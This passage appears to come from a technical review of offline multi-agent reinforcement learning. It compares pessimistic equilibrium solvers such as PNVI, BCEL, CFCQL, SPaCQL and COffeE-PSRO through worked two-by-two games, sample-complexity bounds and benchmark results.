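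Zhang and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm exists for correlated or coarse correlated equilibria, even when the game fits in a table. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* makes progress on coarse correlated equilibria. Its data are comparisons between pairs of recorded games, and an attacker may have altered a fraction ε of these comparisons. The paper's two methods for Nash equilibria minimise an estimated gap over all joint policies and are impractical for the same reason as BCEL.

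The third method looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium in a linear Markov game. It works backwards through the steps and, in each state, sets up a one-move game using high estimates of the value of deviations and low estimates of the value of the current strategy. The players repeatedly adjust their strategies with Optimistic Hedge, an algorithm that shifts probability towards actions that have done well. The average of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. If the data satisfy unilateral coverage, the remaining gap is of order √ε once the dataset is large and the algorithm has run long enough. The running time is quasi-polynomial, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

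### Solvers on the two-by-two games

The two games in Cui and Du's impossibility proof are a good test because they allow an exact calculation. They differ only in the payoff x for (a2, b1), which is 0 in Game 1 and 1 in Game 2. The data omit x, but the other three payoffs are known exactly. The row player is again the maximiser.

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a2 | x | 0.75 |

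A solver that fills the cell with 0 chooses (a1, b1), which the previous section showed has a gap of 0.75 if x is really 1. A solver that fills it with 1 chooses (a2, b2). If x is really 0, the row player can earn 0.75 against b2 and the column player can hold a2 to 0, so the gap is again 0.75.

PNVI uses both guesses. It takes the row player's strategy, a1, from its lower table (Game 1) and the column player's strategy, b2, from its upper table (Game 2). The pair (a1, b2) is not an equilibrium of either game. The row player can earn 0.75 against b2, and the column player can concede only 0.25 against a1. Neither figure depends on x, so the gap is 0.5 in both games and the computable bound, U₁ − L₁ = 0.75 − 0.25, is exact.

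It might seem that a solver designed to minimise regret would do better. It doesn't, because in two-player zero-sum games its objective separates into the same two problems. Zhang and colleagues show this for the version of their objective that adds the players' regrets:

(the most the row player could earn against ν, using upper estimates) − (the least the column player could concede against μ, using lower estimates).

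The first part depends only on ν and the second only on μ, so minimising the whole means choosing each player's strategy separately, as PNVI does in this example. BCEL uses the larger of the two regrets instead of their sum, but it also picks (a1, b2), where its estimate for each player is 0.25.

The coin toss from the previous section still gives the best possible guarantee, 0.25. The row player's best response to it earns 0.375 + 0.5x and the column player's best response concedes 0.125 + 0.5x, so x cancels out of the gap. BCEL's objective, however, sets x to 1 in the first expression and to 0 in the second, which gives a bound of 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75. This is larger than the worst-case gap because no single game has both values of x. The solver rejects the coin toss because (a1, b2) has a smaller bound, 0.5.

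Nguyen and Wellman, who later built on BCEL with a practical component called R2D, describe BCEL as minimising worst-case regret, though more precisely it minimises an upper bound on that regret. A solver that minimised the exact worst-case gap would have to use the same value of x for the deviation and for the strategy it replaces. The corruption-robust method for Nash equilibria under unilateral coverage partly does this. It searches for one set of reward parameters that makes the gap large and uses it in both terms, but it still raises one value and lowers the other to allow for remaining uncertainty.

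A neutral guess also does well in these games. If a solver fills the missing cell with 0.5, halfway between the extremes, a2 is better than a1 against either column and b1 is better than b2 against either row. The solver therefore recommends (a2, b1), the one pair missing from the data. In Game 1 the row player can gain 0.25 by switching to a1, and in Game 2 the column player can gain 0.25 by switching to b2. No other deviation helps either player, so the gap is 0.25 in both games.

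The table gives each solver's duality gap in the two games and in a third game where x is 0.5.

| Solver | Recommendation | x = 0 (Game 1) | x = 0.5 | x = 1 (Game 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume x is 0 | (a1, b1) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Assume x is 1 | (a2, b2) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| PNVI or BCEL | (a1, b2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimise the exact worst-case gap | Both toss a coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
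| Assume x is 0.5 | (a2, b1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The coin toss is one of several solutions with the smallest worst-case gap. Another is (a2, b1), which is better than the coin toss for every x strictly between 0 and 1.

Player-by-player pessimism lowers the largest gap from 0.75 to 0.5 compared with trusting an extreme guess, but it raises the average gap from 0.375 to 0.5 if Games 1 and 2 are equally likely. The neutral guess is better than pessimism in all three columns, but its error can't be seen from the estimate. With x set to 0.5, (a2, b1) has an estimated gap of 0 and looks like an exact equilibrium, while PNVI's bound of 0.5 is correct whatever x is.

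Guarantees are also possible without pessimism. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) describes pessimism as the standard approach in offline game learning, but gives an analysis that does without it for games with a KL penalty, which reduces a player's payoff for departing from a fixed reference policy.

In an ordinary game, a neutral guess can fail even when the data contain everything that PNVI needs. One of the games in the previous section has payoffs from −1 to 1, and the data contain the whole cross around the equilibrium (a1, b1):

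| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | −1 | ? |

The midpoint of the range is 0, the same guess that can lead a simulator-based solver to (a1, b2) and a gap of 1. A pessimistic solver uses −1 when choosing for the row player, so it picks a1, which guarantees a payoff of 0. It uses 1 when choosing for the column player, which makes b2 risky, but playing b1 at least half the time holds the row player to 0. The floor and the ceiling are both 0, so the solver has found an equilibrium and can prove it from the data.

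## What happens to pessimism as the number of agents grows?

Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, joint actions. Even if a million records all came from the same state, they would cover at most about a tenth of these. A solver that penalises every unrecorded joint action therefore penalises roughly 90% or more of the joint actions available.

An equilibrium can still be easy to cover. Suppose ten agents each have five actions in a one-move game. If each agent's equilibrium strategy is a single action, unilateral coverage requires 41 joint actions, made up of the equilibrium and four deviations by each agent. If every agent mixes over all five actions, it requires every joint action.

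### Two players

The data that Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration (PNVI) needs grow with AB, the number of joint actions of two players. Cui and Du left open whether they have to. Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, showed that they do not. Their algorithm, VI-LCB-Game, handles discounted two-player zero-sum games with a table of states. To bring each player within ε of the game's value, it needs about

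C S (A + B) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

independent records, ignoring constants and logarithms. C is a variant of the coverage coefficient C* and is never larger than it. Yan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can need substantially fewer records in the worst case.

Like PNVI, VI-LCB-Game still has a separate penalty for each joint action. A small change to the earlier proof for PNVI shows how such penalties can lead to a sum, A + B. That proof added up the penalties when the maximiser's equilibrium strategy μ* plays against ν′, which may mix all B of the minimiser's actions. But against a fixed μ*, the minimiser always has a best response that uses one action per state. Comparing μ* with that response leaves only A action pairs to count in each state, and the same step for the other player leaves B.

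This argument helps much less with ten agents. One agent's deviation can be a single action, but the other nine may all be playing mixed strategies, which leaves 5⁹ (about two million) combinations of actions.

### Bounding the value of a whole strategy

In their paper on general-sum games, Cui and Du avoid the product by measuring the uncertainty of a whole strategy's value. They illustrate the idea with the average of m unknown quantities, each observed n/m times. The error in each estimate is about √(m/n). Subtracting a penalty of that size from every estimate lowers the average by √(m/n), as if every estimate were too high by that much. But independent errors partly cancel, so the error in the average is only about √(1/n). With 100 quantities and 10,000 observations, penalizing the average directly reduces the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01.

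For two players using strategies μ and ν in one state, the two kinds of penalty are proportional to

Σ μ(a) ν(b) / √n(a, b) when each joint action has its own penalty, and

√( Σ μ(a)² ν(b)² / n(a, b) ) with what Cui and Du call a strategy-wise bonus.

Here n(a, b) is the number of times the joint action (a, b) appears in the data. If both players choose uniformly and the data cover every joint action equally, the strategy-wise bonus is smaller by a factor of √(AB).

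Part of this saving is lost because the solver picks its strategy after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for every strategy at once. This multiplies the penalty by the square root of log N, where N is the number of points in a fine grid of strategies. Describing both players' strategies in a state takes about A + B probabilities, so log N grows roughly as A + B. The penalty therefore grows with √(A + B) instead of √(AB). For ten agents with five actions each, the sum of the action counts is 50 and their product is 9,765,625.

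If every player uses a single action, the formula has only one term, so errors cannot cancel. The strategy-wise bonus then has no advantage over an ordinary penalty.

With n recorded games of H steps, Cui and Du's bound on the duality gap in two-player zero-sum games is of order

√( H⁴ S (A + B) C* / n ).

For m players in a general-sum game, their bound on the players' total regret is of order

m H² S √( C* (A₁ + … + Aₘ) / n ),

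where Aⱼ is the number of actions of player j. (The paper's corollary drops the factor m, but its theorem includes it.) Both results assume unilateral coverage, independent records and a game small enough for a table. The general-sum solver may also have to check every set of strategies, as explained earlier.

The coefficient C* can itself grow exponentially with the number of agents. Suppose the ten agents have an equilibrium in which each uses one action. If the data come from uniformly random play, the equilibrium makes up one record in 9,765,625, so C* is 9,765,625. If the data are instead spread evenly over the equilibrium and the 40 joint actions in which exactly one agent deviates from it, C* is 41. The bounds therefore help with large teams only when enough of the data lie near an equilibrium.

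### Penalising one agent at a time

Most experiments with pessimism and many agents involve cooperative tasks, in which all agents receive the same reward. The simplest approach treats the team as one learner and applies conservative Q-learning to its joint actions, lowering the values of unfamiliar ones. Shao, Qu and colleagues (2023) call this MACQL and show in *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that its penalty can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

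For agent i in a given state, let ρᵢ be the average of πᵢ(a)/βᵢ(a) over the actions its learned policy πᵢ takes, where βᵢ is its behaviour policy. If the recorded agents acted independently, MACQL lowers the estimated value of the team's policy by

α (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₙ − 1).

Suppose ten recorded agents chose uniformly among five actions, and each learned policy always takes a single action. Every ρᵢ is then 5, so the penalty is 9,765,624α. A much smaller α would offset this, but it would also nearly remove the 4α penalty that applies when only one agent departs from the data.

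Shao and colleagues' method, CFCQL, computes a penalty for each agent separately. It samples that agent's action from its learned policy and takes the other agents' actions from the data. The total is a weighted average,

α ( λ₁(ρ₁ − 1) + … + λₙ(ρₙ − 1) ),

with weights that add up to 1. In the example it is 4α, however many agents there are. The weights can be equal or can favour agents whose policies depart further from the data. Shao and colleagues proved that a large enough α still keeps the estimated value of the team's policy at or below its true value in recorded states.

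In a task where agents must space themselves evenly along a line, MACQL's performance fell sharply relative to the experts' as the number of agents grew, while CFCQL's stayed roughly constant. Both methods learned from 1,000 recorded games by expert agents. The difference was also large in StarCraft, where each agent controls one unit in a battle. On expert data for a map with five units against six, CFCQL won 84% of games and MACQL won 1%. Behaviour cloning won 82%, however, so on these data most of CFCQL's advantage over MACQL came from avoiding excessive pessimism.

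### When the search fails

Conservative learning can also fail in teams when there is no joint penalty. In *Plan Better Amid Conservatism*, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2021) gave each agent a value function that depended only on its own observation and action. In a task where each agent had to cover a different landmark, conservative Q-learning's improvement over the behaviour policy shrank sharply as the team grew from one agent to five.

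Pan and colleagues traced the problem to how each policy searched its value function. The policy moved in whatever direction raised the estimated value, but the function had several peaks, and the policy could stop at a low one. A single agent stuck on a poor action could spoil the result for the whole team. When they assigned each agent its own landmark and rewarded it separately, performance no longer fell as they added agents.

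OMAR improves the search for high-value actions without changing the value estimates. It repeatedly samples many candidate actions, moving the sampling towards those with higher estimated values. It then pulls the policy towards the best candidate while continuing the usual gradient updates. On a task with three agents and three landmarks, the score rose from 20 to 38 with data recorded during a policy's training, and from 98 to 115 with expert data. OMAR also helped a single learner in a large maze, where the score rose from 95 to 158. Poor search therefore affects single agents too, although one agent's mistake can do more damage in a team.

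### Partial Action Replacement

CFCQL's penalty changes one agent's action at a time. *Partial Action Replacement* (Jin and Montana, 2025) extends the idea to the target that Q-learning uses to update its estimates. An ordinary target values the next state using actions from every agent's learned policy, and the resulting joint action is usually unrecorded. Partial action replacement keeps some of the recorded actions.

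Their main algorithm, SPaCQL, trains ten Q networks and computes each target as follows.

1. For each k from 1 to the number of agents n, it picks k agents at random. It replaces their recorded next actions with actions from their learned policies and leaves the other agents' actions as recorded.
2. It measures uₖ, the standard deviation of the ten networks' estimates for the resulting joint action.
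3. It takes the lowest estimate for each k and averages these across k, with weights proportional to 1/uₖ. The target is the recorded reward plus γ times this average.

With three agents, if the disagreement is 1, 2 and 4 when the target replaces k = 1, 2 and 3 agents' actions, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The target therefore replaces about 1.6 agents' actions on average. SPaCQL also keeps CFCQL's penalty.

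Replacing only one agent's action is not always best. On the three-landmark task, a version that always did this scored higher than CFCQL with random data (78 against 62) but lower with expert data (97 against 112). Experts coordinate closely, so changing even one agent's action may produce a combination that never occurred in the data.

Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and in the data they either both keep left or both keep right. Both actions succeed in each robot's data, but if one robot learns to keep left and the other learns to keep right, they collide. *CODA* (2026) calls this offline coordination failure, in which agents choose actions that are individually optimal according to the data but incompatible. Changing one robot's action in a recorded pair leads to a collision that isn't in the data, while changing both may produce another recorded pair.

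### The value-error bound

Jin and Montana measure an agent's departure from the data by total variation, TV(πᵢ, βᵢ), the share of its probability that would have to move to turn the behaviour policy into the learned one. If the recorded agents acted independently and rewards lie between −1 and 1, their bound is

|V − V̂| ≤ E₁ + E₂ + (4γ/(1 − γ)²) Σᵢ TV(πᵢ, βᵢ).

V is the true value of the learned policies and V̂ is its estimate. E₁ is the largest difference between the values of actions under the learned policies and under optimal ones. E₂ is the largest difference between the optimal values and the learned estimates. The theorem also assumes that similar inputs to the Q function get similar estimates, which a neural network does not guarantee.

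The last term adds up the agents' departures instead of multiplying them. If three agents change 10%, 10% and 20% of their behaviour, the sum is 0.4. When the recorded agents did not act independently, the bound also adds κ, the total variation distance between their joint behaviour and that of independent agents with the same individual habits. κ is 0.5 in the corridor and never exceeds 1, however many agents there are.

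This is weaker evidence for pessimism in large teams than it seems. With γ = 0.99, the last term is 39,600 times the sum of the departures, while two returns can differ by at most 200. The term is therefore informative only if the departures add up to less than about 0.005, which for ten agents means each changes less than about 0.05% of its behaviour on average.

E₁ and E₂ are also maxima over every joint action, including unrecorded ones, and the theorem doesn't bound them. If V and V̂ average over the same states and actions, E₁ + E₂ bounds the error without the last term. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the total error grows only linearly. A lemma behind the theorem is more useful. It shows that the shift in the states a team visits grows at most in proportion to the sum of its members' departures.

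For SPaCQL, Jin and Montana replace the sum with the average agent's departure multiplied by the expected number of agents replaced in each target. But all the agents follow their learned policies during play, so replacing fewer of them in training does not reduce how far the team departs from the data.

### Benchmark results

SPaCQL had the best score on 10 of 16 tasks in Jin and Montana's comparison. It led on every dataset from random play and every dataset recorded during a policy's training, but on none from experts. *Learning Partial Action Replacement in Offline MARL* (Jin and Montana, 2026) then introduced PLCQL, which learns how many agents' actions to replace in each state. PLCQL chooses one number per update instead of trying every possible number, and it had the best score on 21 of 32 tasks.

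The table averages the reported scores over three simple tasks in which agents cover landmarks or chase prey. Random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Data | MACQL | OMAR | CFCQL | SPaCQL | PLCQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 28 | 17 | 70 | 87 | 89 |
| Recorded during training | 17 | 43 | 66 | 84 | 97 |
| Medium policy | 46 | 63 | 76 | 80 | 91 |
| Expert policy | 73 | 114 | 117 | 112 | 117 |

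The gains are largest on varied, low-quality data. On expert data, DoF, which uses a diffusion model, averaged 132, higher than every other method in the table. The largest StarCraft team in the tests of CFCQL and PLCQL had six agents, so these results provide little evidence about teams of ten or more.

Jin and Montana copied the scores of the older methods from other papers, which is risky in this field. In *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL*, Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024) trained simple baselines on 47 datasets from earlier work, including data from the OMAR and CFCQL papers. On 35 of them, the better baseline matched or beat the best published score. Two of the four baselines were behaviour cloning and a version of conservative Q-learning in which each agent learned separately. Choosing the better baseline for each dataset slightly favours the baselines, but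 their settings were the same across all scenarios in each environment.

Formanek and colleagues also found that five papers used names like MACQL for very different algorithms. On one StarCraft map, conservative Q-learning outperformed cloning after 25,000 training steps but did worse than it after 50,000.

More recent results show similar problems. On a StarCraft dataset recorded during training, Shao and colleagues reported win rates of 55% for CFCQL, 33% for cloning and 12% for MACQL. On the same map and type of data, *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) reports 52% for CFCQL, 57% for cloning and 42% for MACQL, which puts cloning first. *MASTARS* (2026) added artificial games to the training data and raised average scores on the simple tasks by 33% for CFCQL and 39% for OMAR, so changing the data can matter as much as changing the algorithm.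 The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes multi-agent evaluation as fragile and warns that a method can look strong because of a particular map, number of agents or random seed.

### Why a shared reward makes the problem easier

In a cooperative task, a joint strategy with the highest possible team reward is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent could only gain by deviating if the team's reward could go higher. A team can therefore search for a high-reward strategy without checking each agent's deviations separately. If it underestimates the value of a joint action missing from the data, it may miss a better plan, but no teammate has a reason to use that action against it.

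When agents have conflicting interests, the same low estimate can make a solver overlook an opponent's best reply. Keeping the other agents' recorded actions doesn't solve this. If every buyer in the billing data paid without an audit, a solver that changes only the supplier's action still chooses to pad the bills, because that is the best response to past buyers.

The value-error bound also offers little protection here. It is small only if every agent stays close to its recorded behaviour. A team can train its members to do this, but it can't restrict an opponent. If buyers who always paid start auditing every bill, their total variation from the data is 1, the largest possible. The benchmark scores don't measure this risk because they record the reward a team earns, not how much an opponent could gain by changing strategy.

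## Has pessimism lowered regret in practical game solvers?

PNVI and BCEL have guarantees but are impractical in large games. COffeE-PSRO, short for Conservative Offline Exploration PSRO, gives up those guarantees to use neural networks. Nguyen and Wellman tested it on the bargaining game against a similar solver without pessimism. COffeE-PSRO had significantly lower regret on records of random play, but not on records of equilibrium play.

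### How COffeE-PSRO works

The solver first trains four simulators on the dataset and averages their predictions. PSRO supplies both players' policies, so the simulators don't have to predict how anyone bargains. The next state also follows directly from the latest offer, so the main difficulty is predicting the payoffs from a deal.

Disagreement among the simulators serves as the measure of uncertainty. If rᵢʲ is simulator j's prediction of player i's reward, then

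ρ(s, a) = max over pairs j, k of Σᵢ | rᵢʲ(s, a) − rᵢᵏ(s, a) |.

This is the largest difference between any two simulators' predicted rewards, summed over both players. Nguyen and Wellman adapted the idea from MOPO, but they compare rewards instead of next states because rewards worked better in their experiments.

When the solver trains a response to the other player's current mixture, it subtracts λρ from the average predicted reward at each step. The main experiments use λ = 4, a heavy penalty. If the simulators' predictions of the learner's reward for a familiar deal range from 4.9 to 5.1, and they all predict the same reward for the partner, then ρ is 0.2 and the deal counts as 5 − 0.8 = 4.2. For an unusual deal with an average prediction of 7 and a range from 6 to 8, ρ is 2 and the deal counts as 7 − 8 = −1. Failing to agree gives a reward of 0, so the learner does better in training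 by letting the talks fail.

This penalty covers only play against the current mixture. Unilateral coverage also requires data on what happens when the other player deviates, so COffeE-PSRO adds a second kind of training game. With probability α, the opponent acts at random and the learner's only reward is −λρ. The full objective is

(1 − α) E[ Σ (r̄ᵢ − λρ) against the current mixture ] − α E[ Σ λρ against random play ],

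where r̄ᵢ is the average predicted reward. The second term favours policies that keep play where the simulators agree, whatever the other side does. In the main version, α starts at 0.2 and falls to zero over the first 10 of 40 iterations.

The solver then adds the new policy to the list and fills in the payoff table as ordinary PSRO does, without the penalty λρ. A meta-strategy solver uses the table to choose the next mixture.

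### The R2D update

The usual choice for that last step is replicator dynamics (RD). It raises the probability of a listed policy when the policy does better than the player's current mixture, and lowers it when the policy does worse:

Δσₖ = σₖ [ uₖ − u(σ) ].

Here σₖ is the probability of policy k, uₖ is its payoff against the other player's mixture, and u(σ) is the payoff of the player's own mixture.

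Nguyen and Wellman replace this with Robust Replicator Dynamics (R2D), which borrows BCEL's use of high and low estimates. Let Uₖ and Lₖ be the highest and lowest payoffs that any of the four simulators predicts for policy k, and L(σ) the lowest prediction for the current mixture. The update is

Δσₖ = σₖ [ (Uₖ − L(σ)) − (max over j ≠ k of Uⱼ − Lₖ) ].

The first bracket is the most the player might gain by switching to policy k. The second is the most the player might regret choosing k over another policy on the list.

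These changes may not add up to zero, so the probabilities must be rescaled after each step. L(σ) is the same for every policy, so it has no lasting effect after rescaling. Which policies gain probability therefore depends on Uₖ + Lₖ minus the highest U among the other policies. In the following invented example, a player has two policies on the list.

| Policy | Four predictions | Average | Worst-case regret | R2D score |
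|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 7 − 5 = 2 | 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 |
| Bold | 2, 4, 5, 7 | 4.5 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 7 + 2 − 5 = 4 |

RD favours the cautious policy, which has the higher average. A rule that minimised worst-case regret between the two would also favour it. R2D favours the bold policy, because a high upper estimate both raises a policy's own score and lowers the other policy's.

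This makes sense when the other player trains against the mixture. A policy that might earn 7 is a possible threat, and the next response should be able to handle it. It is harder to justify when the mixture is the final recommendation. R2D is a heuristic, and neither it nor RD is guaranteed to converge.

### A response is also a test

In PSRO, each new response is both a candidate for the final solution and a test of the current mixture. If the response earns more than the mixture, the mixture is not an equilibrium. Penalising uncertainty produces safer candidates, but it can hide a profitable deviation that the test is meant to detect.

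Suppose that in the billing game the supplier always pads and the buyer always pays, and that the data contain few audits of padded bills. Three simulators predict that such an audit costs the buyer 0, and the fourth predicts 1. The buyer now pays 3, so auditing is cheaper in all four simulators. However, the predictions differ by 1 for each player, so ρ is 2 and the penalty is 8. The penalty raises the estimated cost of auditing from the average of 0.25 to 8.25, so the buyer keeps paying during training. The solver finds no profitable deviation from these strategies, even though their true duality gap is 3. Any λ above 1.375 has the same effect.

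The α term applies to the supplier's side. Suppose the simulators agree about audits of honest bills. Against a buyer who chooses at random, padding then has an average ρ of 1 and honesty has a ρ of 0. With α = 0.2, padding scores 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 × 1 = 1.6 and honesty scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the supplier still pads. Honesty scores higher only if α is above one third. The α term can steer the solver towards candidates whose deviations are well understood, but it does not make the solver search for a deviation that would expose a bad candidate.

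R2D uses the most favourable prediction for each policy, so it would count auditing as a threat if the auditing policy were on its list. But R2D takes its maximum only over policies already on the list, and the penalty has kept the auditing policy off it. The list does begin with a policy that acts at random, which in this tiny game would audit half the bills and expose the padding.

In bargaining, random play is a much weaker test. Nguyen and Wellman's rules for drawing the items allow between 16 and 36 ways to divide them. A player who picks at random from these divisions plus the option to accept will accept only about one offer in 26.

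A solver could instead train two responses at each iteration, a penalised one as a candidate and an optimistic one as a test. BCEL does something similar in theory by using high estimates for deviations. Nguyen and Wellman did not test this two-response method. The optimistic test would make the solver more likely to reject good solutions, because some deviations would wrongly appear profitable.

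### The bargaining experiment

Nguyen and Wellman used datasets of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 games. The players acted at random in half of the datasets, and in the other half they followed a mixture of five equilibria, each from a separate run of ordinary PSRO in the real game. Every solver had 10 trials of 40 iterations for each of the six combinations of size and play, with a fresh dataset for each trial.

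The main baseline was the PSRO version of Offline Equilibrium Finding (OEF), which is COffeE-PSRO with λ and α set to zero. A second baseline mixed OEF's policies with a clone of the recorded players, giving the clone a weight of 0.2.

To measure regret in the real game, they trained new opponents against the solutions from the last 20 iterations. Each player's regret is the most that player could gain by switching to one of these new policies or to one the solver had already generated. The reported figure is the sum of both players' regrets and, like any estimate of this kind, may be too low. For scale, the full set of items is worth about 17.5 points to each player on average.

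The table shows average regret when R2D chooses the final mixture. The second half of each column heading gives the meta-strategy solver used during the search.

| Data | COffeE-PSRO, R2D | COffeE-PSRO, RD | OEF, R2D | OEF, RD | OEF with cloning, RD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random games | 3.98 | 3.76 | 4.90 | 4.88 | 3.79 |
| 1,000 random games | 2.12 | 2.85 | 3.25 | 3.68 | 2.92 |
| 2,000 random games | 1.40 | 2.42 | 1.93 | 2.79 | 2.65 |
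| 500 equilibrium games | 1.96 | 2.15 | 2.47 | 2.11 | 2.65 |
| 1,000 equilibrium games | 1.22 | 1.34 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 1.98 |
| 2,000 equilibrium games | 0.64 | 1.30 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 1.82 |

With 2,000 random games, COffeE-PSRO with R2D had about half the regret of OEF with RD, 1.40 against 2.79. The difference between the two methods was significant at the 0.05 level on all three random datasets (P = 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, from the smallest dataset to the largest) but on none of the equilibrium datasets (P = 0.22, 0.92 and 0.06). With 1,000 equilibrium games, OEF had slightly lower regret, 1.01 against 1.22.

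The P-values appear to come from one-sided tests, which check only whether COffeE-PSRO has lower regret. In a two-sided test, the P-value for 2,000 random games would be just above 0.05, mainly because OEF's results varied so much. Their standard deviation was 1.98, against 0.36 for COffeE-PSRO. Pessimism lowered the solver's average regret and made its results more consistent.

The result for 1,000 random games probably overstates how well COffeE-PSRO performs. Like Li and colleagues, Nguyen and Wellman tuned their solver in the real game. They chose λ and α on the data from 1,000 random games, which favours settings that did well by chance in the trials, and kept the same values for the other five types of data.

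### Which part of the solver helped?

The middle columns of the table show the separate effects of penalised training and of using R2D during the search. With 2,000 random games, R2D alone lowered OEF's regret from 2.79 to 1.93, penalised training alone lowered it to 2.42, and the two together lowered it to 1.40.

With 2,000 equilibrium games, R2D alone lowered regret from 0.96 to 0.73, while penalised training alone raised it to 1.30. Combining the two gave 0.64, but the difference between 0.64 and 0.73 could easily be due to chance. Penalised training with RD also did worse than OEF with RD on 1,000 equilibrium games. One would expect this if the penalty hid profitable deviations, but the experiment did not test for that directly.

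R2D also helped when it replaced RD only for the final choice of mixture in OEF with RD, lowering regret on all six types of data by between 0.06 and 0.49. This step trains no new policies, so it adds some caution to an existing solver with little extra computation.

With 500 random games, OEF with cloning had a regret of 3.79 and COffeE-PSRO with R2D had 3.98. The difference is not significant, but this is the only type of data on which COffeE-PSRO's full machinery had no advantage over simple cloning. About three in ten random games end in a deal, so the dataset contains only about 150 examples of a deal's payoff. Nguyen and Wellman suggest that such a small dataset gives the solver too little information about where to be cautious. Cloning may have helped by making the final policies depend less on the simulator. It cannot have helped by copying good play, because the recorded players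 acted at random.

### Why cloning equilibrium players failed

Cloning did worst on the equilibrium data, even though the players who generated it had the best strategies. With 2,000 games, OEF with cloning had a regret of 1.82, almost twice its regret without cloning. Li and colleagues, by contrast, had found that cloning worked well on expert data in two-player poker.

The difference comes from the type of game. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can combine strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium, but this is not true in general-sum games such as bargaining.

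Suppose two players divide 10 points by naming their demands at the same time. Each gets what they asked for if the demands add up to at most 10, and nothing otherwise. Demands of 8 and 2 are an equilibrium, in either order. If the dataset contains both orders equally often, a clone of each player demands 8 half the time and 2 otherwise. In a quarter of games, both clones demand 8 and get nothing.

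Each clone earns 3 on average. A player who always demanded 8 against the other clone would earn 4, so the players' regrets add up to 2. Every recorded game came from an equilibrium, but neither clone has information about which one the other is following.

The weight of 0.2 was also best on random data but not on equilibrium data. With a weight of zero, the method would have been the same as OEF, which did better on all three equilibrium datasets.

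### Filling in missing payoffs, or declining to answer

*COPSRO* (2025), by Zhengdao Shao, Zhuang and colleagues, uses a different kind of record, which gives payoffs for only some combinations of policies. (The Shao and colleagues who developed CFCQL are a different group.) According to Nguyen and Wellman, COPSRO selects equilibria using conservative critics, which estimate values cautiously, and low-rank matrix completion. The latter fills gaps in a payoff table by assuming that a few underlying factors explain the whole table.

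Cui and Du's two-by-two games show how much matrix completion depends on that assumption. In its simplest form, completion treats each row as a multiple of the others. The recorded payoffs in the second column are 0.5 and 0.75, so the second row would be 1.5 times the first. The missing payoff would then be 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, but the true values in the two games are 0 and 1. Completion can greatly reduce the data needed when payoffs follow a simple pattern, but a single missing deviation may not fit it. Nguyen and Wellman did not include COPSRO in their comparison, so its effect on regret in the bargaining game is unknown.

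The method in *Rank Without an Oracle* (Wang, Cao and Tang, 2026) chooses how complex a payoff model should be, for instance whether it should include the joint effect of two players' actions or of three. Before choosing, it lists the strategies that every candidate model recommends and every deviation from them. If the data cannot support an estimate for one of these, or the estimate is too imprecise, the method returns no answer.

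They justify this with two three-player games that, like Cui and Du's two games, produce identical data. An action missing from the data would have an average payoff of 0.50 in one game and 0.55 in the other, and no test of the data can identify the game more reliably than a coin toss.

Wang and colleagues also show why ordinary accuracy checks can miss errors about deviations. Suppose buyers audited 2% of bills in the recorded play, and a payoff model is wrong only about audits of padded bills. The error has little effect on the model's average accuracy on that data, but it has 50 times as much weight in estimates of payoffs when a buyer audits every bill.

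When the method does return a solution, it gives an upper limit on how far that solution is from a coarse correlated equilibrium. The limit is the sum of three quantities: the gap the model predicts, the largest likely error about recommended play, and the largest likely error about a deviation. In simulated games with three, five and eight players, the method returned solutions far less often when coverage was weak. It lowered average regret compared with choosing models by ordinary accuracy, but did worse in some individual games.

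### Offline Fictitious Self-Play

The solver in *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) handles zero-sum games without a learned simulator. It reweights the recorded games so that they resemble play against a different opponent.

Suppose the recorded buyers audited 2% of bills, and the solver has to train a supplier against a buyer who audits half. Each audited bill gets a weight of 0.5/0.02 = 25, and each unaudited bill gets 0.5/0.98, or about 0.51. In a longer game, the weight is the product of these ratios over the opponent's moves, so a few records can dominate the training. To keep training stable, Chen and colleagues draw records in proportion to their weights instead of multiplying the training error by them. Neither method can correct for opponent actions that never appear in the records.

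Each iteration then has three steps.

1. For each player, the solver reweights the data to match the average of the other player's past policies.
2. It trains a response on the reweighted data with a single-learner offline method, usually conservative Q-learning (CQL).
3. It adds the response to the average and updates the probabilities stored with each record.

After training, the player picks one of the trained policies at random before each game. In ordinary fictitious play, where the players can try out exact responses, their average strategies approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

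A version of rock-paper-scissors shows why the second step needs caution. The second player has an extra action, Rock2, which works like Rock. The data contain only one example of it, a win against Scissors. A solver without a penalty estimates that Rock2 always wins and always plays it, so an opponent can beat it every time with Paper. CQL lowers the estimated value of this rare action, and the solver's regret falls to a low level.

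Chen and colleagues also tested the solver on Leduc poker, the board game Oshi-Zumo and a larger version of Kuhn poker, with 10,000 recorded games per dataset. The solver had the lowest NashConv in most cases. Cloning did about as well on expert data, while OEF without its cloning component failed on most datasets.

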